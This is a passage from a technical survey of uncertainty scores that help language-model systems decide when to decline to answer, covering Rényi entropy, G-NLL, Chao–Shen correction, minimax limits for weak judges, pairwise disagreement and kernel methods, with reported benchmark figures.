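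Semantic entropy ranks lower in more recent comparisons. McCabe and colleagues tested it against a range of alternatives on four question sets, using five open models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters. Three methods tied for first, and each did better overall than every version of semantic entropy. One of them, kernel language entropy, weights disagreement by how much the answers differ in meaning. The other two estimate how many different answers the model could give, including any the sample missed.

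The success of these two counts is odd, because a count ignores how often the model gives each answer. A model that answers 1869 in 98% of runs and splits the other 2% between two other years has a count of 3, the same as the model in the Suez example. Still, the success of the counts fits the argument that scattered answers reveal ignorance, and it suggests that Shannon entropy may give too little weight to rare answers.

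### From Shannon to Rényi and Tsallis

Two families of entropies let a designer adjust that weight. Alfréd Rényi proposed one in 1961 and Constantino Tsallis popularized the other in 1988. Both raise each share to a power α, called the order, and add up the results:

Rényi: H = ln(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

Tsallis: T = (1 − Σ p^α) / (α − 1)

Raising shares to a high power shrinks small ones much more than large ones, so high orders depend mostly on the top answer. Low orders give rare answers more influence. These are the scores for the Suez question, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

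| Order | Rényi | Tsallis | Same ranking as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2 | Number of answers |
| 1/2 | 0.99 | 1.28 | |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Shannon entropy |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.54 | Gini impurity |
| Infinite | 0.51 | 0 | Top-answer error (Rényi only) |

At order 1 the Rényi and Tsallis formulas both divide zero by zero, but as the order α approaches 1 they approach −Σ p ln p, which is Shannon entropy. At order 2 Tsallis entropy is Gini impurity, and Rényi entropy is −ln Σ p². As the order grows without limit, the largest share dominates the sum, and Rényi entropy approaches −ln of that share, which rises and falls with top-answer error. Tsallis entropy goes to zero for every question because its denominator keeps growing, so it isn't useful at infinite order.

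At any finite order, the two families rank questions identically. The Rényi formula can be solved for the sum, which gives Σ p^α = e^((1−α)H). Putting this into the Tsallis formula gives

T = (1 − e^((1−α)H)) / (α − 1)

The slope of the Tsallis entropy T with respect to the Rényi entropy H of the same order α is e^((1−α)H). This is always positive, so the two entropies rise together and give the same risk–coverage curve and AUROC. A threshold set on one only has to be converted to the other's scale. Rényi entropies add across independent questions, but Tsallis entropies don't. Unlike Rényi entropies, Tsallis entropies are concave at every positive order, so each is the Bayes risk of some loss.

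The order of the Rényi entropy affects which question ranks as more uncertain. The Wimbledon question, whose answers are split evenly between two champions, scores 0.69 at every order, while the Suez question's score falls from 1.10 to 0.51 as the order rises. The Suez question ranks as more uncertain until slightly above order 3, and the Wimbledon question does at higher orders.

Choosing an order is therefore another way of choosing a loss. A defender of entropy can still argue that one order works well across many tasks, a claim that experiments can test.

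### Tests of different orders

*Free Lunch Uncertainty* (Potraghloo, Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues, 2026) compares different orders of Rényi entropy on mathematics problems. It uses a decoding method that develops many candidate solutions (called particles) in parallel, periodically dropping the less promising ones and duplicating the others. The method also estimates Σ p^α over all complete solutions, which gives the Rényi entropy of order α without extra computation. For other orders, the paper computes the entropy of the next word fragment at each step and adds up the steps.

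They tested four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on two sets of problems, MATH500 and the easier GSM8K. Averaged over the four models, the AUROC figures are:

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/2 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Order 1 (Shannon) | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Order 4 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Log-probability of the returned solution | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Order 1 divided by length | 0.58 | 0.73 |
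| Length alone | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Across 13 settings, including some not in the table, order 1/2 was the best of the scores that need no extra computation in 10. When the system declined the 20% of MATH500 problems with the highest order-1/2 scores, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math got 86.0% of the remaining problems right, compared with 75.8% of the full set. For every 100 problems, the system declined 20, of which the model would have got 13 wrong and 7 right.

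Order 4 does little better than the log-probability because the largest share, m, limits how much the entropy can vary. For any order α above 1, the sum Σ p^α is at least m^α and at most m^(α−1), so Rényi entropy lies between −ln m and α/(α − 1) times that amount. At order 4, it can exceed −ln m by at most a third. High orders therefore add little to what the top option already shows, while orders up to 1 have no such upper limit.

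The Rényi entropy of order 1/2, H, also measures how hard the model's answer is to guess. If someone guesses by drawing at random from a distribution of their choice, the smallest possible average number of draws needed to reach the answer is e^H, which is 2.7 for the Suez question. Potraghloo and colleagues use this number as a measure of search effort and add up its logarithm over the steps of a solution.

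These results concern multi-step mathematics, where harder problems tend to need longer solutions. On MATH500, length alone predicts errors fairly well, so any score summed over steps benefits. But order 1/2 still beat log-probability when Potraghloo and colleagues compared only solutions of similar length. On GSM8K, where length predicts errors poorly, averaged entropy did as well as summed entropy. On MATH500, dividing by length lowered performance from 0.83 to 0.58, which may partly explain the poor results Oh and colleagues got by averaging over an agent's turns.

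*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) replaces Shannon entropy over meanings with Rényi entropy of order 2. It reports consistent gains over earlier methods in 116 experiments on four question sets, with models of up to 13 billion parameters. The full method also adjusts the probability of each answer, using a technique from quantum physics that estimates how unstable that probability is, so the gains are not evidence for order 2 by itself. Order 2 alone would rank the same groups exactly as Gini impurity does.

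### One greedy answer against ten samples

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, question whether a system needs the ten samples. They replace log loss with zero-one loss and apply it to whole strings of words. The uncertainty is then one minus the probability of the most likely string. The negative logarithm of that probability gives the same ranking and is the Rényi entropy of infinite order over strings.

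No one can search every possible string for the most likely one. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely word fragment at each step. Their score, called G-NLL, is the negative log-likelihood of the resulting string:

G-NLL = −Σ ln(probability of the top fragment at each step)

If an answer has three fragments with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the whole answer has a probability of 0.68 and a G-NLL of 0.38. The system needs only one run and no entailment model.

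They tested six models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon Mamba with 7 billion, each in a basic version and one tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP, a set of elementary mathematics problems. The models answered once in short phrases and once in full sentences. The entropy methods had ten samples per question, and G-NLL had one. These are the average AUROC figures:

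| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.721 |
| Semantic entropy, from counts | 0.707 |
| Semantic entropy, from probabilities | 0.690 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.677 |

G-NLL did best in 13 of the 18 combinations of model, answer length and grading method. Its average gain over the best entropy method is small, but it uses roughly a tenth as much compute for sampling.

The flaw in working with strings is that paraphrases split the probability of an answer. In the Suez samples, the most common string, "1869", has a share of 0.3, but the answer it expresses has 0.6. A model that is certain of a fact but can phrase it in ten equally likely ways would look less certain than one that is undecided between two dates and always writes them as bare numbers. The results are consistent with this. G-NLL won 10 of the 12 comparisons with short phrases but only 3 of the 6 with full sentences, where there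 are more ways to say the same thing. None of the scores worked well on full sentences, with AUROCs between about 0.53 and 0.65.

The results are less clearly evidence against entropy as a measure, because each system had to estimate its measure, and some measures are easier to estimate than others. Aichberger and colleagues show this with an artificial language of 20 fragments and strings of length 4, small enough to compute the true values. Greedy decoding usually came close to the true probability of the best string, while estimates of entropy still varied widely after many samples. G-NLL also had the advantage of scoring the same greedy answer that the researchers marked right or wrong, whereas entropy gives a question the same score whichever answer the system shows.

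A cleaner test would group the same ten samples by meaning and compare the entropy of the groups with the largest group's share of the samples. Aichberger and colleagues define this share, which they call the maximum cluster probability, but leave the experiment to future work. On TriviaQA, they show that better approximations of the most likely string predict errors better. A single string sampled at random did worse than the greedy one, and a wider search did slightly better.

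The mathematics results favor entropy instead. Potraghloo and colleagues tested a log-probability measure similar to G-NLL, and summed Shannon entropy beat it in all eight main settings, by between 0.004 and 0.051. A short factual answer gives the model few choices beyond the fact itself, but a long solution involves many, and its probability indicates little about how many other solutions the model might have written.

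### Why ten samples give too low an entropy

If the true shares for the Suez question are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rarest answer will be missing from about 35% of sets of ten samples. In those sets, the computed entropy can be at most ln 2, or 0.69, although the true value is 0.90. Some sets will overstate the entropy, but the estimate is too low on average because entropy is concave, so random errors in the shares lower it more than they raise it.

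The shortfall in the scores grows with the number of possible answers, so it is largest on the questions where the model's answers vary most. It can therefore change the ranking of questions, which a uniform shortfall would not. McCabe and colleagues measured the error by comparing ten-sample estimates with values computed from 100 samples. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that can have up to 15 reference answers, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. This means a typical error of about 1.3 or 1.4 nats on a scale that ends at 2.30.

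Ecologists have the same problem when they count species from a small catch, and their solution starts with the species seen only once. If many of the samples are one-offs, there are probably others still to find. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of probability that belongs to answers already seen, is

C = 1 − (answers seen once) / (samples)

For the Suez question, 1867 is the only answer that appears once, so C is 0.9. The estimated number of possible answers is 3/0.9, or about 3.3.

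The Chao–Shen correction uses this to adjust the entropy. It multiplies every share by C, which sets aside some probability for unseen answers. It then divides each answer's contribution to the entropy by the chance that an answer with that share would appear in the sample. Common answers hardly change, while rare ones count for more because they also stand in for similar answers that the sample missed. The Suez question's entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06, so a system with a limit of 1 nat would now decline to answer it.

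The correction fails when all ten answers differ, because C is then zero. McCabe and colleagues add a second estimate of the number of answers, based on how strongly the entailment model links each pair, and use the larger of the two. This hybrid reduced the error for every model and question set they tested, to between 0.69 and 0.83 on BioASQ. It also detected wrong answers better than the other versions of semantic entropy, including one that used the models' probabilities. Those probabilities don't solve the problem because they cover only the sampled answers.

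Order 2 is easier to estimate than Shannon entropy, which has no unbiased estimate that allows for unseen answers. The share of sample pairs that disagree is an unbiased estimate of Gini impurity, the order-2 measure. In the Suez sample, 27 of the 45 pairs disagree, which gives 0.60, compared with 0.54 from the usual formula. With ten samples the unbiased figure is always 10/9 of the usual one, so the correction never changes the ranking of questions.

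### When the judge of equivalence is unreliable

All of these corrections assume that the system has grouped the answers correctly, but the entailment model makes mistakes. If it fails to match "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" with the other answers of 1869, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.17. If it wrongly treats 1859 and 1867 as equivalent, the entropy falls to 0.67. Drawing more samples is only limited help, because the same entailment model has to compare them too.

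Three papers from late 2026 study how well any method could do with such a judge. They analyze the minimax risk, which is the squared error of the best possible method on the distribution that is hardest for it. Yu and Liu (2026), in *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, consider a judge that calls two answers equivalent with probability q if their meanings differ and q + Δ if they match, where q and Δ are known. A perfect judge would have q = 0 and Δ = 1. The theory covers weak judges, for which nΔ² is close to zero, where n is the number of answers. Such a judge reveals almost nothing about the meaning of any single answer.

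The entropy can still be estimated in some of these cases without sorting the answers into groups. The system links k answers in a chain or a branching tree, subtracts q from the verdict on each link, divides each result by Δ, and multiplies them together. The average product over many such trees estimates the chance that k random answers all share a meaning, which is Σ p^k. If there are at most K meanings, the sums for k from 2 to K are enough to calculate each meaning's share p, and then the entropy.

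The difficulty increases with k. For three possible meanings, the squared error is on the order of (n³Δ⁴)^(−1/2), so if Δ is halved, the system needs about two and a half times as many answers for the same accuracy. For five meanings, it needs about three times as many. Distributions with several rare meanings are the hardest, because a tiny change in the measured sums can then correspond to a much larger change in entropy.

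A judge whose accuracy varies makes things worse. In *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026), Yu and Liu examine one that recognizes paraphrases of some answers more readily than others, perhaps because some are short and some are long. In *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) let the chance of a false match depend on the pair, as it might for two nearby dates. To compare the cases, set Δ = n^(−γ), so that a larger γ means a weaker judge. Each type of judge has a limit on γ, and from that limit on no method can bring the worst-case error to zero, however many answers it collects. For three meanings the limits are:

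| Judge | Limit on γ |
|---|---|
| Equally accurate for all meanings | 3/4 |
| False matches depend on the pair, easier cases | 2/3 |
| False matches depend on the pair, harder cases | 5/8 |
| Recognition of paraphrases depends on the meaning | 5/8 |

The judge in the last row can have a lower limit than the judge in the first row even if it recognizes every meaning at least as well. Knowing its exact error rates doesn't help enough, because the system can't tell which rate applies to a given pair of answers without knowing what they mean.

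These results concern very large samples and very inaccurate judges. With 10,000 answers, a γ of 3/4 corresponds to a Δ of 0.001, whereas a working entailment model is far more accurate and is usually given ten answers. Yu and Liu don't evaluate the constants in their lower bounds, so the formulas can't predict a real system's error. They also assume that the judge's mistakes on different pairs are independent, which is doubtful for a model that consistently misreads a particular phrasing.

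The theory gives a reason to prefer order 2 when the judge is weak but equally accurate for all meanings. Gini impurity, the order-2 measure, requires only the chance that two answers match, which is the easiest of the sums to estimate. The bounds of Yu and Liu imply that its limit on γ is at least 1 for any number of meanings, while the limit for Shannon entropy falls from 3/4 towards 1/2 as the number of meanings grows. Part of this advantage is lost when the judge's accuracy varies across meanings, because the average then gives too much weight to the meanings that the judge recognizes most easily.

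## The case for variance and disagreement weighted by meaning

Shannon entropy depends on the probabilities of a model's answers but not on how far apart the answers are. Suppose a model splits its belief evenly between 1912 and 1913 for the date of a shipwreck, and evenly between 1812 and 1912 for the date of a treaty. Both questions have an entropy of 0.693 nats, a Gini impurity of 0.5 and a top-answer error of 0.5. But the variance is 0.25 for the shipwreck and 2,500 for the treaty, because the variance of two equally likely numbers is a quarter of the squared distance between them. Someone sketching a rough timeline could use either date for the shipwreck but should not rely on either date for the treaty.

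Supporters of variance argue that a near miss usually does less harm than a large error, so a system should be more willing to answer when its likely errors are small. This is a special case of choosing the measure by how much harm errors do, since variance is the Bayes risk under squared loss. Supporters also claim that, in practice, the distance between answers can stand in for harm when nobody has specified how harmful each error is.

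Measuring the distance between answers also gives a lower bound on the model's average error. If a model's samples split evenly between 1812 and 1912, they miss the true year by at least 50 years on average, whatever the true year is. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann prove in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) that the average loss of the samples can't be lower than the Bayes risk, which is the lowest average loss that any answer could have against the samples. This is because the true answer is one of the candidates. The bound holds however poor the model's probabilities are, but a low Bayes risk doesn't guarantee a low loss, because samples that agree with each other can all be wrong.

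Variance works only for numerical answers, and it depends on their units. If a model's answers are split evenly between 65 and 66 million years for when the dinosaurs went extinct, their variance is 250 billion years squared, but few people would consider that a worse error than being unsure of a treaty's date by a century. A system that handles all kinds of questions needs a common scale and a way to measure the distance between answers that aren't numbers.

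### Expected pairwise disagreement

Let d(y, y′) be any measure of how different two answers are, with a value of zero for identical answers. Draw two answers independently from the answer distribution and take their average distance:

Q = E[d(Y, Y′)] = Σ p(y) p(y′) d(y, y′)

This is Rao's quadratic entropy, which dates from 1982. Two familiar measures are special cases of it.

If d is 1 for different answers and 0 for identical ones, Q is the probability that two samples differ. This equals 1 − Σ p², which is the Gini impurity.

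If d is the squared distance between two numbers, then

E[(Y − Y′)²] = E[Y²] − 2E[Y]E[Y′] + E[Y′²] = 2(E[Y²] − E[Y]²)

which is twice the variance. For the treaty, half of all pairs differ by 100 years, so Q is half of 10,000, or twice 2,500.

Gini impurity is a kind of variance. Each possible answer has an indicator, which is 1 if a sample is that answer and 0 if it isn't. The indicator for an answer with probability p has variance p − p². Because the probabilities sum to 1, these variances add up to 1 − Σ p², which is the Gini impurity. Geometrically, this is the variance of the samples when each possible answer is a point and all the points are equally far apart.

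An embedding model moves the corners by turning each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that Q is the total variance of the vectors when d is one minus the cosine similarity and every vector has length 1. Q then equals 1 − ‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vectors' average. If all the vectors point the same way, their average has length 1 and the variance is 0. If they point in many directions, they largely cancel out, which makes the average short and the variance high.

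### A random answer, the best answer and the answer shown

In the formula for Q, one draw represents the system's answer and the other represents the truth, so pairwise disagreement is the expected loss of a system that shows the user a random answer. It is easy to confuse with the Bayes risk, which is the expected loss of the best single answer. Papers on text generation call this the minimum Bayes risk.

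Take the Suez question again, with shares of 0.6 on 1869, 0.3 on 1859 and 0.1 on 1867, and let the loss be the size of the error in years. The expected losses are:

- 1869: 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2 years
- 1867: 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.6 years
- 1859: 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.8 years

The minimum Bayes risk is 3.2 years. The pairwise disagreement, which is the average of the three losses weighted by how often the model gives each answer, is 4.3 years.

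Whether the difference affects the ranking of questions depends on the distance:

| Distance | Loss of a random answer | Loss of the best answer | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different or not | Gini impurity | Top-answer error | No |
| Absolute difference | Average gap between two samples | Average distance from the median | No |
| Squared difference | Twice the variance | Variance | Yes |
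| One minus cosine similarity | 1 − ‖μ‖² | 1 − ‖μ‖ | Yes |

Tomov and colleagues derive the best-answer loss in the last row. It assumes that the system can reply with any point in the space of meanings, including one that matches no sample and perhaps no sentence. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the random answer's expected loss is at most twice the best answer's, which limits how much the two scores can differ even where their rankings do.

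A third case is a chatbot that shows its first sample. Before it draws the sample, its expected loss is the pairwise disagreement. Afterwards, it can calculate the expected loss of that particular answer. Suppose that declining the Suez question is as bad as an error of 5 years. The pairwise disagreement is 4.3 years, so a rule based on it shows every sample. A rule based on the expected loss of the sampled answer shows 1869 or 1867 but withholds 1859, which lowers the average loss from 4.3 to 3.8 years.

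### Similarity as a utility

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no judgment on whether two answers have the same meaning. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe a case where this is misleading. A model consistently gives the same answer but draws on many supporting facts and mentions different ones each time. Few of its full replies imply one another, so semantic entropy is as high as if the model gave a different answer each time.

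Wang and Holmes start instead from a utility, which scores how well one reply serves the user if another is correct. The system compares candidate replies with samples from the model and gives the candidate with the highest average utility. Its uncertainty is the expected loss of that reply, where loss is negative utility. They argue that deriving the measure from a loss leaves no arbitrary choice about how to combine many similarities into one score. Because the measure depends on how the system chooses its reply, systems that choose differently need different measures. For a system that shows one random sample, the measure is the average loss over pairs of samples.

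Wang and Holmes tested whether models' expected losses matched their actual losses, as Chow's rule requires. They took 1,000 questions from each of five sets, removed some with outdated answers, and drew ten samples per question from 2024 models. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how consistent one answer was with another, and these ratings served as the utility. Expected losses generally matched actual losses better than the models' stated confidence did, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The comparison somewhat favoured the utility-based measure, because only that measure used the ratings. Wang and Holmes also warn that cruder scores may do better when a model's probabilities are badly off.

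### Kernel entropy

Gruber and Buettner (2024), in *A Bias-Variance-Covariance Decomposition of Kernel Scores for Generative Models*, reach pairwise disagreement from a different loss. A kernel is a similarity function that behaves like the inner product of two vectors. The system's response is a whole distribution F over answers, and if the truth is y, its loss is the kernel score:

S(F, y) = E[k(X, X′)] − 2E[k(X, y)]

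Here X and X′ are independent draws from F. Write ⟨F, B⟩ for the average similarity between a draw from F and a draw from B. For someone with beliefs B, the expected loss is

⟨F, F⟩ − 2⟨F, B⟩ = ⟨F − B, F − B⟩ − ⟨B, B⟩

The first term on the right is a squared distance between the forecast and the beliefs. An honest forecast makes it zero, so the Bayes risk is −⟨B, B⟩, the negative of the average similarity between two samples. Gruber and Buettner call this the kernel entropy. If every answer has a similarity of 1 to itself, adding 1 to the kernel entropy gives Rao's quadratic entropy with d = 1 − k. With all-or-nothing similarity, the kernel score is the Brier loss minus 1. Pairwise disagreement therefore measures both the loss of a random answer and the loss of an honest forecast, as Gini impurity does.

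Gruber and Buettner compared kernel entropy with semantic entropy and four other scores, using various sizes of Meta's 2022 OPT models. The test questions were 17,943 from TriviaQA and 7,983 from CoQA, where each question is part of a conversation about a passage. An answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer was above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kernel entropy, computed on embeddings, was the best predictor of correct answers in almost every case.

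For synthetic speech, by contrast, kernel entropy had a strong negative correlation with error, because the model's recordings varied least on the sentences it reproduced worst. A system that declined whenever kernel entropy was high would have withheld its better recordings. Deriving a measure from a loss guarantees that it equals the expected loss under the model's predictive distribution, but in this experiment that distribution was systematically too narrow where the model performed poorly.

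### Kernel Language Entropy

The measure in *Kernel Language Entropy* by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) has a similar name but works differently. The system puts the similarities between n samples in an n-by-n table and rescales it so that the diagonal adds up to 1. The table's eigenvalues are then non-negative and add up to 1, like probabilities, and the score is their Shannon entropy. This is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states.

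For two equally common answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If 1812 and 1912 have a similarity of 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 0.69, the same as ordinary entropy. If 1912 and 1913 have a similarity of 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and the score is 0.20. When all similarities are 0 or 1, the eigenvalues are the shares of the groups, so the score equals semantic entropy.

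In the version that worked best, an entailment model scores each pair of answers in both directions, giving 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The sum of the two scores is the strength of the link between the answers. A formula for how heat spreads through a network then converts the links into similarities, so two answers can count as similar partly because both are strongly linked to a third.

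Nikitin and colleagues don't derive the score from a loss. A matching loss would exist if the similarity between any two answers were fixed in advance, because the von Neumann entropy is concave and every concave measure is the Bayes risk of some loss. But in the heat version, the similarity of two answers depends on which other answers the model produced, so this argument doesn't apply.

They tested 12 models on five question sets with ten samples per question. The method beat each of the older ones in most of the 60 combinations. These are AUROC figures for the two largest models, averaged over the five sets:

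| Score | Llama 2 70B Chat | Falcon 40B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel Language Entropy, heat version | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Heat version mixed with semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.75 |

In these tests another language model marked each answer right or wrong, with no credit for a near miss. The gains therefore can't come from users' tolerance of small errors, which was the original reason for weighting by distance. Graded similarity may help by softening the entailment model's mistakes, since a missed paraphrase no longer counts as a completely different answer. Another possibility is that a model whose answers are close together tends to know more about the subject, so its top answer is more likely to be right. In either case, similarity is evidence about the chance of error, and a defender of top-answer error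 could use it to estimate that chance better.

### Minimum Bayes risk methods and CoCoA

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk*, score the answer that the system is about to show. They compare it with other samples using a small model that rates how close two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The average of one minus this similarity is the expected loss of the shown answer, so it follows from an explicit loss. Their main method, CoCoA, multiplies the average by the model's doubt about the exact wording:

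CoCoA = u(y*) × average of (1 − s(y*, y))

Here y* is the shown answer, s is the similarity, and u is a measure of doubt such as one minus the probability of the string y*.

Vashurin and colleagues present the product, too, as a Bayes risk, with u(y*)(1 − s) as the loss. But u depends on the model's own probabilities, so the same wrong answer would do more harm under this loss if the model had considered it less likely, which is not how errors affect users. Suppose that similarity is 1 for identical strings and 0 for all others. Both factors are then one minus the probability of the shown string. If that string is the most likely one, CoCoA is the square of top-answer error over strings, which is not the Bayes risk of any loss that is independent of the model's probabilities.

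The tests used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vashurin and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from a perfect ranking each score achieved when the system declined up to half of its inputs. A random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. These are averages over the three models:

| Score | Question answering | Translation | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
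| Average dissimilarity | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| String probability | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| CoCoA | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.32 |

The advantage is largest for translation, where outputs could earn partial marks and a slightly wrong sentence lost little. CoCoA predicts quality well, whether or not it has a sound derivation. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it may require too much computation where speed is critical. Vashurin and colleagues offer a version that requires less, in which a small network estimates the average dissimilarity from the model's internal activity, so the system needs to generate only one answer. This version scored 0.48 for question answering.

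They also replaced the comparison between the shown answer and the samples with an average over all pairs, and the results got worse, as the theory predicts for a system that shows a chosen answer. Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, found the opposite in German-to-English translation. Their system showed the output with the highest expected utility, but declining based on the average expected utility of all outputs worked slightly better than declining based on that of the shown output. The advantage was larger when the candidates came from beam search, which collects only high-probability strings and so doesn't represent the model's probability distribution accurately. Noise may also play a part, since the highest of several rough estimates is often highest by luck, and averaging them all gives a steadier measure.

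Tomov and colleagues tested the effect of fitting the distance to the task. They converted answers into a structure, such as a set of names or a network of facts, and chose a distance for each structure. With 20 samples from each of four models, the minimum Bayes risk was the best predictor of quality on four of the five structures. The exception was TriviaQA, where the distance had only two values, right or wrong. There the minimum Bayes risk was the same as top-answer error, and it did about as well as its rivals. Distance helped where the marking allowed partial credit, which supports the original argument more directly than the results for Kernel Language Entropy do.

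In their scheme, the best response can be no answer. For example, three samples might respectively name the Pacific, the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean as the ocean that borders the United States. If each wrongly included or omitted name adds a penalty of 1, the best set is empty because no name appears in more than half of the samples.

### Distance between programs

Computer programs allow a more objective test of distance, because a system can run them and compare their results. In *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, He, Sharma and David (2026) sampled ten programs for each task and ran each on the same ten automatically generated inputs. They grouped programs with identical results and measured the distance between two groups as the share of inputs on which their results differed, with slightly lower penalties when both programs crashed.

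He and colleagues computed two scores. The first, SDE, adds up p(i) × p(j) × d(i, j) over all pairs of groups. It counts each pair once, so it is half of Rao's quadratic entropy and gives the same ranking. The second, DSDE, is the average distance of all the samples from the program that the user would see. They tested both on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and measured how well each score predicted that the first program would fail. The AUROC figures were:

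| Model | DSDE | SDE | DiffTrust | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The very large gap between DSDE and semantic entropy doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because the semantic entropy baseline used a language model to judge whether programs were equivalent, while DSDE ran them. He and colleagues didn't report ordinary entropy or Gini impurity for the groups they got by running the programs, which would have been the natural control. DiffTrust is a closer comparison because it also runs the programs and compares the leading one with the alternatives, but it counts any disagreement as total. It also uses different test inputs and a different formula, so the gain from grading the disagreements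 is probably smaller than the table suggests.

The two new scores use the same groups and distances, so comparing them is cleaner. DSDE beat SDE by 0.007 to 0.018 for all four models, but SDE was ahead by 0.009 for another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. He and colleagues suggest that the model's first program was less typical of its other programs. Measuring from the shown answer seems to help a little, but far less than the choice of how to compare answers.

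DSDE's AUROC fell to 0.67 on BigCodeBench, whose tasks often allow several valid outputs, even after He and colleagues changed the grouping to check whether programs met the specification. DSDE was faster than semantic entropy, taking about 6 seconds per task compared with 13. It needed only three programs and three inputs to reach an AUROC of 0.78.

### Small differences that matter

Critics can object that the similarity function is in effect a loss function, chosen by whoever trained the similarity model. Such a model learns which sentences are about the same thing, so it may rate two sentences as similar even when they differ in a dose or the word "not". Vashurin and colleagues concede that generic similarity scores may miss subtle errors in tasks that need precise reasoning.

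Suppose a model's answers split evenly between "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg", and a similarity model rates the two as 0.95 alike. Half of all pairs differ, so the pairwise disagreement is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. On another question, the answers split evenly between a short and a long way of recommending 5 mg, which the similarity model rates as 0.85 alike, so the disagreement is 0.075. If the system can answer only one of the questions, it will answer the first because its disagreement is lower, even though that answer could be a tenfold overdose.

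*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) addresses half of this problem. It splits the average distance into a part within groups of equivalent answers and a part between groups, and argues that only the second part reflects real disagreement. Grouping first would lower the score of the two phrasings from 0.075 to zero, but the two doses would still score only 0.025 because their groups are too close together.

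A defender can also reply that every measure needs a similarity function. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) breaks most existing methods into two parts, an operator that compares pairs of answers and an aggregator that combines the comparisons into a score. For semantic entropy, the operator is the entailment model. It too can confuse two doses, and its all-or-nothing verdicts treat every difference in meaning as equally serious, so graded measures are not the only ones with a hidden loss. But when an all-or-nothing operator detects a difference, it counts that difference in full, and overstating a difference is the safer mistake in medicine.

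The designer could instead define a distance for the task, as Tomov and colleagues do. For doses, it might be the logarithm of their ratio, so that 5 mg and 50 mg are as far apart as 50 mg and 500 mg. The system must then recognize questions about doses, and someone must decide how a tenfold overdose compares with a wrong date. A simpler safeguard is to add a fixed penalty for any difference in meaning. Because Q is a weighted sum of distances, averaging a "different or not" distance with the graded one gives a score halfway between Gini impurity and the graded disagreement. The two doses would score 0.26 instead of 0.025. The mixed version of Kernel Language Entropy in the table above is similar, and its AUROC was about two points lower than the purely graded version's.

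Pairwise disagreement has another flaw that no choice of distance can fix. In the elevator example, claiming a capacity of twelve when the limit is eight has a loss of 10, and the opposite error has a loss of 1. If the model gives eight a probability of 0.2 and twelve a probability of 0.8, a random answer has an expected loss of 0.16 × 10 + 0.16 × 1, or 1.76. Swapping the probabilities gives the same expected loss, because the answer and the truth come from the same distribution and each error is as likely as its opposite. But the minimum Bayes risk is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. If declining has a loss of 0.5, a system that gives the best answer should decline in the first case and reply "eight" in the second, and no threshold on pairwise disagreement can produce both decisions.

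## The view that only the model's ignorance should trigger refusal

All the measures discussed so far give a high score to any question on which a model's answers vary widely, whether or not a better model could have answered it. Suppose someone asks for the chance that a fair coin will land heads. No model could give a better forecast than 50%, but that forecast has the highest entropy possible with two outcomes, so a system that declines when entropy is high would withhold it.

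The fourth view is that a model should decline only when its expected loss is avoidable, meaning that a predictor who knew the true distribution of answers would do better. If the coin has two heads and the model still assigns a 50% probability to heads, it should decline, because someone who had inspected the coin would give a much better forecast. The model should answer if the coin is fair, since inspecting it wouldn't help.

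### Charging only for avoidable loss

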